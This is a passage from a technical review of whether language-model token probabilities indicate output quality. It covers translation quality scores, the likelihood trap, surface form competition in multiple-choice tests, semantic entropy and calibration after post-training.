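| Dinh and Niehues, 2026 | Tower | Probably a product | Other systems' | People | 0.094 (Pearson) |
| Wu and Monz | Tower, fine-tuned | Average log-probability | Other systems' | People | 0.515–0.54 (Spearman) |

The source of the translations doesn't explain the gap, because Dinh and Niehues's correlations were lower when Tower scored other systems' output, the setting in which Wu and Monz got their high figures. The use of Spearman correlation doesn't explain it either if the average log-probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, because a Spearman correlation of 0.515 would then correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.53.

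But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Fomicheva and colleagues also used an average and got only 0.208 for German. Their translations were nearly all good, and their system was far older than Tower. Wu and Monz's test set may have contained translations that varied more in quality.

Entropy gives some indirect evidence, because all these researchers average it over the tokens. In Fomicheva and colleagues' tests, average log-probability and entropy did about equally well, with mean correlations of 0.413 and 0.403 over the six language pairs. In Dinh and Niehues's 2025 test of Tower on English to German, entropy reached 0.399 and raw probability only 0.158. If average log-probability normally does about as well as entropy, it might have reached about 0.4 there too. For DeltaLM, however, entropy was no better than raw probability.

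The direct test would calculate the product and the average for the same translations and compare both with the same human ratings. None of these papers reports this test, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap is due to averaging.

### What averaging does about ambiguity

Part of the failure that Dinh and Niehues attribute to ambiguity is therefore probably due to length and to the use of Pearson correlation on a product of token probabilities. Their comparison of BoostedProb with raw probability changes two things at once, because BoostedProb adds up the probabilities of the dominant tokens and also averages over the text. A comparison with entropy is fairer, since both are averages, and BoostedProb led by only 0.01 to 0.08 for Tower and NLLB. Even that lead doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because ambiguity also makes entropy perform worse.

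Length and ambiguity are also hard to separate, because longer texts usually contain more choices between good words. If the good 20-token text from the earlier example were twice as long, with the same share of these choices, the product of its token probabilities would fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. Their geometric mean would stay the same, so averaging removes the part of the ambiguity penalty that grows with length.

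Averaging doesn't remove the penalty for having more choices per token. A standard legal phrase may have only one accepted translation, while a casual remark of the same length may have dozens. Averaging divides both log-probabilities by the same number, so the casual remark still scores lower. This is also why the good 20-token text had a lower average than the bad one.

Wu and colleagues' training doesn't solve this problem either. Equally good translations of a sentence still have to share the probability. The correlation part of the loss only compares translations of the same sentence, so it can train a model to score a good translation above a bad one, but it doesn't directly train the model to score good translations of different sentences equally.

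Average log-probability can still be useful. If most sentences in a test have a similar number of choices per token, they receive a similar penalty and their ranking changes little. The correlations of 0.5 and above suggest that differences in quality can outweigh differences in ambiguity, at least when quality varies enough.

### Models score their own translations too high

Wu and Monz found a more serious problem on the test set for the 2025 translation competition, where their model scored its own translations much higher than those of other systems. They had missed this in their earlier tests because none of those translations came from the model.

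They link the bias to systems that look for the most probable translation, for example with beam search. Such a system chooses its translation for its high probability, so it is unfair to use the same probability to compare that translation with others. A better translation from elsewhere can easily score lower.

Average log-probability penalizes a translator for choosing less probable words, even when they are equally good. Suppose a model gives "begin" a probability of 0.6 and "start" 0.4, and that a 20-token translation contains ten choices like this one, with every other token having probability 1. If the model always writes the more probable word, its translation has a geometric mean token probability of 0.77. A human translator who picks the less probable word half the time gets 0.70 for a translation that is just as good. Averaging over the tokens doesn't remove this difference, because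 both translations have the same length.

Fomicheva and colleagues avoided this bias because each of their systems scored only its own translations. A translation service would use the score the same way to find its own doubtful sentences. The bias matters when someone uses one model's probabilities to compare several systems, especially if that model is one of them.

Wu and Monz entered the competition's quality estimation task anyway, using Google's Gemma 3 12B with the training described above. They trained it on GPT-4o-mini's translations of the competition's source texts, so the training data included the test's source texts but not the human ratings. Because they also entered the model in the translation task, they expected it to give its own translations the highest scores if the test included them.

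*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the official results for 48 scoring systems and 16 language pairs. For single segments, the main measure was how often a system ranked translations of the same source text in the same order as the human raters did. Comparing translations of the same text removes the effect of differences in ambiguity between source texts, but it does not reduce the effect of a model's bias toward its own wording. People rated only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most, and this half probably included many texts with several good translations.

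Scoring systems based on large language models, the category that includes Wu and Monz's entry, did poorly on single segments. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which measure how similar a translation is to a human reference, made up the top three groups in the ranking. They beat even the scoring models trained on human ratings, a result that Lavie and colleagues call surprising and can't yet fully explain. All three need a reference translation, so they can't replace likelihood when none is available.

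## Stories and other open-ended text: when the most probable output is poor

Because probability is divided among the good wordings, a bad output can be more probable than any one of them, even if it is less probable than all of them combined. Researchers studied this first in translation and later in news text and stories, where a prompt can have an enormous number of good continuations.

### Empty translations

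Translation systems normally use beam search, which can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the program abandons a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one so far. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a standard English-to-German model:

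| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. Beam search produced good translations only because it did not find these empty ones. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

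This can happen even if a model almost never leaves a sentence untranslated. The good 20-token text from the earlier example has 1,024 equally good versions. Suppose these are all translations of one sentence, and the model has a 0.001 probability of ending the text before the first word. The good translations share the remaining 0.999 equally, so each has a probability of about 0.000976, slightly less than the empty translation. Sampling from the model's probabilities would produce a good translation 999 times out of 1,000, but a search for the most probable translation would return the empty one.

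Longer sentences make this worse. At twice the length, there are over a million good translations, so the empty translation is the most probable even if its probability is only one in a million. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

To rule out empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, but many were still only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing the log-probability by length worked much better. On the 48% of sentences they used for this test, the translations with the highest average log-probability scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 27.2 for those with the highest total and 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

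Stahlberg and Byrne see the remaining gap of 0.6 as a sign that averaging doesn't fix the underlying model. But the result is encouraging for average log-probability as a quality score, because the search could have picked any bad translation with a high average and still did nearly as well as beam search.

### Copied sentences and other noise

Some highly probable bad outputs come from errors in the training data. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the examples in two standard training sets, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source sentence. A model trained on this data gives the first word of a copy a low probability, but after about three copied words it gives each next word a probability close to 1, because there is only one way to continue copying. A complete copy can therefore be more probable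 than a real translation, which loses probability at every choice between good words.

If a model copies 1% of the time, the copy in the 20-token example is about ten times as probable as any of the 1,024 good translations. Ott and colleagues point out that even a model that matched its training data perfectly could have a copy as its most probable output. They also replaced 1% of the translations in a clean dataset with copies and trained models on the result. BLEU fell by 3.3 points when beam search kept 20 candidates, and by less when it kept fewer.

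Noise can't be the whole explanation. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) cites an experiment in which a translation model gave empty outputs a higher probability than the references, although the training data contained no empty translations. Eikema suggests that the cause is the way models generalise. Most contexts occur only once in the training data, so a model has to treat similar contexts alike to learn from them. If it treats "He painted the old" like "She looked at the colorful", some of the probability for "fence" and "barn" goes to "sky". These small losses add up over a whole text. The idea is plausible, but Eikema offers no experiment to test it.

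Some evidence suggests that models spread their probability more widely than the variation in human writing requires. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of human French translations of the same English sentence, and one scored 44.5 BLEU on average against the other. Pairs of random outputs from their model averaged only 28.6. If human variation were the only reason for the spread, the two averages should be about equal.

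The probability of any one output is also very small. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 translations of each sentence, and together these covered only 24.9% of the model's probability. Eikema and Aziz argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that the most likely translations together have so little probability that the top one is essentially arbitrary.

### A task with few right answers

If ambiguity causes these problems, they should be milder in tasks with fewer valid outputs. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same type of model for both. It measured a sentence's ambiguity by counting the edits needed to turn one human reference into another and dividing by the average length. Translation was much more ambiguous by this measure.

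| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wider beam search | Quality peaks at 4 candidates, then drops sharply | Quality levels off after 10 candidates |
| Most probable output missed | Over 20% of sentences, even with 500 candidates | None with more than 10 candidates |
| Concentration of probability | 1,000 candidates rarely cover half | The top candidate alone averages 40% |

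So the most probable output was a good choice for grammar correction. The two tasks also differ in that a corrected sentence repeats most of the original, which largely fixes its length and wording. The model is therefore unlikely to give an empty correction a high probability, however many valid corrections there are.

Comparisons within each task avoid this difficulty. For English-to-German translation, the rank correlation between a sentence's ambiguity and the total probability of its 100 best candidates was −0.53. For two sets of grammar corrections, it was −0.51 and −0.23. Longer sentences are usually more ambiguous, but Stahlberg and colleagues saw the same pattern among sentences of similar length. In Stahlberg and Kumar's experiment on artificial "English", extra randomness made the most probable translations worse. Together, these results make a good case that ambiguity contributes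 to the problem.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested how probability relates to quality in open-ended text. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to continue the first 20 words of existing texts. Every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long. They asked 146 people to rate 100 continuations with widely varying probabilities on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

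On average, the ratings rose with log-probability until it reached −58.09, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. All the continuations are 30 tokens long, so −58.09 is an average of −1.94 per token, or a geometric mean token probability of 0.14. Dividing by length can't remove the trap, because the length is always the same.

These are some of the continuations that Zhang and colleagues give as examples, for one prompt about an American football team and another about a company's phone menu:

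| Continuation | Log-probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Phone menu: a jumble of names and symbols | −229 | 0.0005 |
| Phone menu: a sensible continuation | −86 | 0.06 |
| Football: a sensible continuation | −74 | 0.08 |
| Phone menu: repeats the prompt | −23 | 0.46 |
| Football: repeats the prompt | −14 | 0.63 |

Repeating the prompt has a high probability for the same reason that copying a source sentence does. Once the model has repeated a few words, the next one is easy to predict.

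The position of the turning point is uncertain because the curve has only 20 points, each an average over five continuations. In a related check, raters also agreed only weakly about which of two continuations was better, with a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The turning point can't be the same for every prompt either. For one prompt, 0.5% of GPT-2's random continuations had a log-probability above the cut-off, but for others nearly half did. Some prompts have more predictable continuations than others, so a fixed cut-off would reject a lot of good text.

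Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the curve to generate better text. Their method, selective sampling, rejects every continuation above the cut-off and favours the most probable ones below it. Raters consistently preferred the output of the other methods, which suggests that log-probability is not a good guide to quality below the cut-off, although the fixed cut-off may partly explain the result.

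In another test, raters compared pairs of continuations with equal log-probabilities. One came from ordinary random sampling and the other from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of tokens that are already likely at each step. Raters clearly preferred the continuations sampled at 0.7. Quality therefore seems to depend on how a text's log-probability is distributed over its tokens as well as on the total.

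### Is good writing close to the entropy?

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation based on information theory. The information content of a text is its negative log-probability, so a less predictable text carries more information:

I(text) = −log P(text)

The entropy H of a model's distribution over whole texts is the average information content of its random outputs. Meister and colleagues propose that people find a text natural if its information content is close to H. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

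A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the difference between typical and most probable outcomes. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with an information content of 51.1 nats. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, which has an information content of 67.3 nats. But 60 heads is a far more likely result than 100 heads, because about 10²⁸ sequences contain exactly 60 heads. The entropy of 100 tosses is also 67.3 nats, so typical sequences have an information content close to the entropy, while that of the most probable sequence is well below it.

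To test the idea on language, Meister and colleagues had GPT-2 write stories and BART summarise news articles, using several methods of choosing tokens. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria, which for the stories were fluency and naturalness. Meister and colleagues estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random outputs, since nobody can measure the entropy of human writing directly.

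They then checked whether each text's information content was within one standard deviation of this entropy. Stories inside this range had significantly higher average ratings than stories outside it. Human-written stories and the model's best stories were also inside this range more often than random outputs were, while the worst stories were often far below it.

These results fit the hypothesis, but fewer than 5% of the texts contained too much information, because most ways of choosing tokens favour probable ones. The experiment therefore shows that texts with very high probability get worse ratings, as Zhang and colleagues had already found, but provides little evidence about whether ratings also fall when texts contain too much information.

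Repetition may explain the low ratings just as well. Repetitive text has low information content, and people dislike it whatever its information content. Separating the two explanations would require highly probable texts that don't repeat themselves, and the experiment didn't control for repetition. Zhang and colleagues' pairs also show that texts with equal information content can differ in quality, although Meister and colleagues could reply that good text needs an information content close to the entropy but that this isn't sufficient.

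If a model predicts human text well, human text should look like a random sample from the model. Most random samples have an information content close to the average, which is the entropy, so human text should too, even if readers have no preference for that amount of information.

Translation is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In Ott and colleagues' tests, beam search produced French translations with much higher token probabilities than either human translations or random outputs from the model, so their information content was well below average. Yet professional translators preferred the beam search translations in 46.4% of cases and the human ones in 42.0%. Low information content did not visibly reduce quality, perhaps because the source sentence already determines a translation's content. A story has no such source, so a highly predictable one may contain little of interest.

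### Improbable words in human writing

People often use words to which a model assigns low probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used forced decoding to see how five open models ranked the words in human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. The word people chose usually ranked first or second, but its rank averaged between 50th and 155th because a minority of the choices were very improbable.

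Many systems truncate the distribution before drawing a token, for example by keeping only the ten most probable tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that this rule would have excluded about 18% of the tokens humans chose. In a separate test with three sizes of GPT-2, it excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of the tokens in function words, such as "the" and "of". A score that rewards high probability therefore penalises many of the words that carry a text's meaning.

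Their results also bear on the entropy hypothesis. Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose information content is closest to the entropy at each step, while nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. When both truncation rules kept 92% of the probability, each excluded 8.8% of the human-chosen tokens, so at the level of single tokens, people's choices were no more concentrated around the entropy than among the most probable options. The share of human tokens that a rule excluded was close to the share of probability it removed, as expected if human text resembles a random sample from the model.

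Garcés Arias and colleagues also looked at human ratings of text quality from earlier research. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.00 for beam search, 2.30 for contrastive search and 3.26 for human writing. Contrastive search chooses among the most probable tokens but penalises those that would make the text repetitive. Its small gain over beam search suggests that avoiding repetition helps but leaves the text well below human quality, although too strong a penalty can make text incoherent.

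The same study reports a correlation of 0.097, which was not statistically significant, between the quality of 300 rated texts and a detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote each one. This shows that text that is hard to detect as machine-written isn't necessarily good. The detector uses both the text's average log-probability under a language model and the variety of its word sequences, so the result doesn't show how well log-probability alone tracks quality.

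### What changes after post-training

Most of this evidence comes from models trained only to predict text or imitate references. Chatbots also go through post-training, which changes their probabilities.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models of seven or eight billion parameters with versions trained to follow instructions, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned version concentrated its probability on fewer answers. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points on average, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.9 to 13.2 points. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that post-trained models tend to be overconfident.

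Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for every answer. After instruction tuning, the five became more alike in all nine comparisons. The variety of word pairs within each explanation rose in some cases and fell in others.

This suggests that a tuned model uses fewer wordings. If so, its own text should lose less probability to other wordings, while an equally good text by a person could score even lower than before. But the study didn't measure the probabilities of the explanations, and explanations of exam answers can vary much less than stories.

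Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) directly studied how probability relates to quality in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, trained to produce responses that score highly under a reward model, which predicts human preferences. The tuned model answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 sampling settings. For each of the 50,000 responses, Tan and colleagues recorded the reward and the log-probability under the model as it was before this training.

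Across single responses, more probable text tended to get a higher reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But when log-probabilities and rewards were averaged over large sets of responses, the correlation between the averages was −0.93, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Settings that produced less probable text on average, such as high temperatures, earned higher rewards on average.

Tan and colleagues explain the negative correlation with a formula for the ideal result of reward training. If p is the probability before training, q the probability after it and r the reward, then

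log q(text) = log p(text) + r(text) ÷ β − log Z

β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the earlier model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In a large random sample from the tuned model, the average of log q is close to a fixed value, the negative of the model's entropy. The averages of log p and r ÷ β must then add up to a constant, so one can rise only if the other falls.

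This argument explains the experiment only loosely, because it treats the average of log q as fixed, but changing the temperature also changes that average. The correlation of −0.93 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Tan and colleagues created thousands of sets by resampling the responses from each setting, so the correlation is in effect based on about 25 settings.

The correlation of 0.38 is more relevant for judging a single response. It also needs some caution, because "quality" here is the score from the reward model used in training, not a human rating. In addition, a customer who reads a chatbot's token probabilities sees q rather than p.

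The formula does suggest a way to correct for shared probability. Rearranging it shows that, for a given prompt, the difference log q − log p depends only on the reward. Suppose that before training a model gives "begin" a probability of 0.5, "start" 0.3 and the wrong word "stop" 0.2, and that the two good words earn the same reward:

| Word | p (before) | r ÷ β | q (after) | log q − log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
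| begin | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| start | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| stop | 0.20 | −1 | 0.03 | −1.81 |

The tuned model still gives "start" a much lower probability than "begin", but the difference in log-probability between the two models is the same for both words and far lower for "stop". Tan and colleagues use this relation to extend their proof to other training methods, but they don't test it as a quality score in their experiments. Such a score would require the token probabilities of both models and would only be as good as the reward. Because Z varies between prompts, the score could be used to rank responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts.

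## Questions whose answer can be worded in several ways

A factual question often has only one right answer, but a model divides that answer's probability among its different wordings, or surface forms, as it does among good translations of a sentence. This harms a score less if the program adds up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning than if it looks up the probability of only one.

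### Multiple choice

A common way to give a language model a multiple-choice test is to show it only the question, use forced decoding to find the probability of each listed answer, and take the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a test question about what people should use to submerge themselves in water. The options include "whirlpool bath", "coffee cup" and "puddle".

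Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the choices include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model is more likely to write "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which aren't among the choices. These synonyms take most of the probability that the model gives to baths. "Puddle" can therefore be more probable than "whirlpool bath", even if the model gives far more total probability to baths than to puddles. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

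They correct for it by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability in the same kind of text without the question:

score = P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | domain)

For this test, the domain is just the end of the prompt, "the answer is:". Some invented figures show the effect:

| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after "the answer is:" alone | Score |
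|---|---|---|---|
| puddle | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 500 |

"Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so even a small probability after the question is a large increase.

Under one condition, the division removes the competition completely. Suppose "whirlpool bath" gets the same share s of the probability for baths with or without the question. Then

score = [s × P(bath | question)] ÷ [s × P(bath | domain)] = P(bath | question) ÷ P(bath | domain)

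The wording "bath" gets only a share of the probability that the model gives to all the ways of wording that answer. Dividing P(bath | question) by P(bath | domain) cancels this share if it is the same in both, so the number of synonyms no longer affects the score. In practice, a question can change which wording is most natural, and then the share doesn't cancel exactly. The division also lowers the score of any answer that is right for many questions.

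Holtzman and colleagues tried the correction on eight versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models from 2019 and 2020. These are some of the percentages of right answers for the largest GPT-3:

| Test | Raw probability | Average log-probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
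| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The corrected score came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. HellaSwag was an exception, probably because many of its wrong options are strange on their own. A strange sentence has a low probability with or without the passage before it, so the division removes this sign that the option is wrong.

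"Surface Form Competition" reversed the questions in COPA to test whether raw probability makes mistakes because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. In the reversed version, the program compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason. The scored text is the same for every option, so no option can lose probability to its synonyms. In the original order, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although they are equally good reasons. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either one.

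The overall results are less convincing than this example. If competition were the main problem, reversing the questions should raise the accuracy of raw probability to about the level of the corrected score. Averaged over the eight models, the accuracy of raw probability was 71.9% in the original order and 72.7% in the reversed order, while the accuracy of the corrected score was 74.8% in the original order. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide part of the gain. But the correction may also help in other ways, such as by removing a general preference for common phrases.

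### How much competition can matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, put a limit on the size of the effect. They add up the probabilities of all the listed answers. Synonyms can't have more than what is left:

competition ≤ 1 − total probability of the listed answers

Competition can't change the model's choice if this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if the whole remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. If the two answers had 0.45 and 0.35 instead, the remainder of 0.20 would exceed the gap of 0.10, and competition could change the result, though the remainder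 might belong to text that doesn't answer the question.

The simplest way to reduce competition is to list the options in the prompt, so that the model can use their wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models with three sets of questions. For the models trained to follow instructions, listing the options and adding two worked examples ensured that competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices.

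Raising the total probability of the listed answers didn't always make the models more accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the format of the prompt and the number of worked examples, then compared accuracy with this total. For FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, the rank correlation was 1.00 on all three tests. For OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, it was between −0.42 and −0.91. The prompts that raised the total also looked less like ordinary text, which may have made a model trained only to predict text less accurate, so the negative correlations don't mean that putting more probability on the listed answers causes mistakes.

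Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the models the options without the question on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The listed answers' share of the probability rose from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy rose only from 24% to 30% (guessing would get 25%). Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points but the listed answers' share by only 3. Seeing the options mainly led the models to use the listed wordings, and seeing the question helped them choose among those wordings.

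Holtzman and colleagues' correction always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options. It usually reduced accuracy with the strongest models, which do best when the prompt lists the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend it only for base models, and only with prompts that omit the options.

These findings limit how much ambiguity can explain. When a prompt leaves out the answer options, those options receive so little of the probability that competition from other wordings could change almost any choice, and the correction's success on such prompts fits the ambiguity argument. But when listing the options nearly eliminated this competition, some models did no better or even got worse, so most of their mistakes must have had another cause. A low probability on a good answer is also harmless in a multiple-choice test if the other options lose just as much. It does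 more harm when a program uses the probability of a single answer to decide whether to trust it.

### Semantic entropy

A user who asks a question without options gives the program no list of answers to compare. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deal with this by measuring how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer rather than the wording. Their score, semantic entropy, has four steps:

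1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

For step 2, a smaller model judges whether each of two answers follows from the other, given the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the answers "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other, so they go into one group. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand, the smaller model agreed with their labels on 92.7% of the pairs from one set of questions and 95.5% from another.

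They give an example with three answers:

| Answer | Probability of the wording | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | (same group) |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to group and the entropy would stay at 0.94. Ordinary entropy is the same in both cases, although the model is much less certain about the capital when the second answer is "Rome".

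Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy from samples by averaging −log p over the groups they find, and their printed formula counts each group once, however probable it is. In the example above, that formula gives 1.20 with grouping and 1.30 without, so nearly all of the improvement disappears. Averaging over the sampled answers instead would give each group the right weight.

The method still worked well in tests with OPT 30B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the answers are in a passage that the model can read. Both scores were higher than those of ordinary entropy. Counting the groups alone gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on TriviaQA most of the signal came from the number of different meanings among the model's answers, which averaged 3.9 for questions it got wrong and 1.9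 for those it got right.

Semantic entropy, like token entropy, has a weakness for judging a particular answer, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. In the Paris example, it is 0.33 whether the model writes "Paris" or "London". The probability of the answer's group would distinguish the two, since it is 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "London".

Grouping answers by meaning corrects for different wordings of the same answer, but not for questions that have several correct answers. The suitable drugs for type 2 diabetes, for example, aren't synonyms, so a well-informed model has a high semantic entropy even though every answer is right.

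Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) state in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the method detects only some false answers, which they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may give a different one each time.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and ten long biographies may not even make the same claims. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, instead group the alternatives for each word of a single text. (BoostedProb is a cheaper version of this idea, since it groups options by their probabilities alone.)

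Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model writing a biography might spread its probability at some step. It could continue with a different claim, such as the year of graduation instead of the subject. It could word the same claim differently, with "art" instead of "painting". Or it could state a different fact, such as "sculpture" instead of "painting". Only the last suggests that the claim may be false, so their score, claim-conditioned probability, leaves out the other two:

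score of a word = P(words with the same meaning) ÷ P(words with the same or a contradictory meaning)

A small model sorts the ten most probable words. It compares the claim so far, ending in the word that the model wrote, with the same text ending in each alternative, and labels the alternative as equivalent, contradictory or unrelated. Suppose a model has written "She studied painting", and these were the options for the last word:

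| Option | Probability | Relation to "painting" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.35 | Unrelated: the sentence would go on to name a place |
| painting | 0.30 | The chosen word |
| art | 0.20 | Equivalent |
| sculpture | 0.10 | Contradictory |
| acting | 0.05 | Contradictory |

Words with the same meaning have a total probability of 0.50, and contradictory words have a total of 0.15. The score is 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or 0.77, compared with a raw probability of 0.30. BoostedProb would treat all five options as dominant and give "painting" a score of 1, which would not reflect the model's uncertainty about the subject.

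The score for a claim is the product of the scores of its words, with grammatical words such as "the" counting as 1. Fadeeva and colleagues used this score to find false claims in biographies written by seven models in four languages. For 100 claims by Vicuna 13B that people had checked against Wikipedia, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the product of the raw probabilities, 0.69 for entropy, and 0.72 for FactScore, a program that looks claims up in Wikipedia.

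A sample of 100 claims is small, and the other tests gave lower figures. When FactScore labeled all of Vicuna's claims, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.66 and raw probability 0.60. On 1,603 Chinese claims checked by people, the figures were 0.64 and 0.52, but asking the model whether each claim was true did nearly as well, at 0.63. For GPT-4's Arabic biographies, grouping made hardly any difference (0.56 against 0.55), perhaps because few of the claims were false.

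Part of the gain, about 0.03 AUROC, came from ignoring grammatical words and had nothing to do with synonyms. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test how much of the rest came from grouping wordings and how much from leaving out unrelated claims. The method added only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies.

### When one answer token gets nearly all the probability

Post-training can create the opposite problem, making a model put too little probability on the alternatives. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. In one experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter from A to D, and the probability of that letter served as the confidence score.

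Many of the models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether it was right or wrong. Mistral's models were an exception. The scores failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones because they were almost always high. Surface form competition can't have affected them, since a letter such as B has no synonyms.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and then gave its letter a probability close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options, and their probabilities were more spread out and better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are responsible, but they couldn't test this without access to the developers' training methods.

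If a reasoning model answering a multiple-choice question ends its reasoning by concluding that B is right, B is almost certain to be the next token, however weak the reasoning was. The letter's high probability shows that it fits the text before it, but is little evidence that the text is correct.

Müller and colleagues go further and argue that such scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones at all, so no later adjustment can help. Their main evidence doesn't prove this, because it consists of calibration plots, which group similar scores into bins. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 would usually fall in the same bin, although answers with 0.9999 might be right more often. An AUROC can detect such a difference, but they chose not to base their conclusions on it.

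In a second experiment, the models wrote long answers, which averaged 286 tokens on the easiest set of questions and 2,403 on the hardest. Claim-conditioned probability was useless here because its product shrank almost to zero over so many tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues designed the method for single claims of a few words, so this failure is stronger evidence against multiplying over long texts than against grouping alternatives. The small model that compares meanings also made mistakes, and a single mistake could dominate the product.

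The only well-calibrated score was the share of ten sampled responses that reached the same final answer. When eight of the ten agreed, their answer was right about 80% of the time. This score doesn't use token probabilities. Responses that explain the same final answer differently still count as agreeing.

Post-trained models were better calibrated here than in the earlier test by Nakkiran and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the format. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately, and rejecting a wrong option counted as a right answer. Müller and colleagues also warn that agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time.

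### Adjusting the temperature

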